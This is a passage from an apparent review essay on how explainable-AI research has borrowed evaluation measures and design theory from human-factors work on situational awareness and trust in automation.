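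Such agents also change as they learn. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report, warned that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of them, especially with little time for training. An engineer who has learned where one version of an agent fails may have to start again with the next. The National Academies committee expected this continued learning to increase the need for both transparency and explanations.

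### What machine-learning researchers have taken up

XAI researchers have borrowed measures from human factors more readily than ways of deciding what to explain. Questionnaires are easy to add to an experiment a team has already planned. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the study of people answering questions with help from a virtual agent, participants filled in a survey of trust in automation from 2000. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* tests explanations of a self-driving car by asking people to predict its actions before and after seeing an explanation, and to rate their confidence. This resembles the prediction task Hoffman and colleagues recommend, though prediction tasks were already common in XAI.

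It is harder to find machine-learning researchers who used human-factors theory to decide what an explanation should contain. Most people who did so have worked in aeronautics, industrial engineering or military laboratories. For example, Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, designed visual explanations around the levels in Chen and colleagues' model, but presented them at a human-factors meeting. Machine-learning researchers who don't follow such meetings could easily miss this work.

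Some work does connect the two fields. Miller, a computer scientist, based evaluative AI on Klein's research. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) cites both the original LIME paper and Lee and See's review of trust in automation. Human-factors researchers have followed XAI too, and the 2018 article on the squad robot mentions DARPA's program in its opening paragraph. These examples can't show how common such borrowing is across thousands of XAI papers.

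The work on reward functions may be the most likely to spread, because it gives developers two quantities that a computer can minimize, and machine-learning researchers are used to working that way. But developers can adopt it without watching an operator at work, so it could also become another measure that researchers optimize without checking whether it helps anyone.
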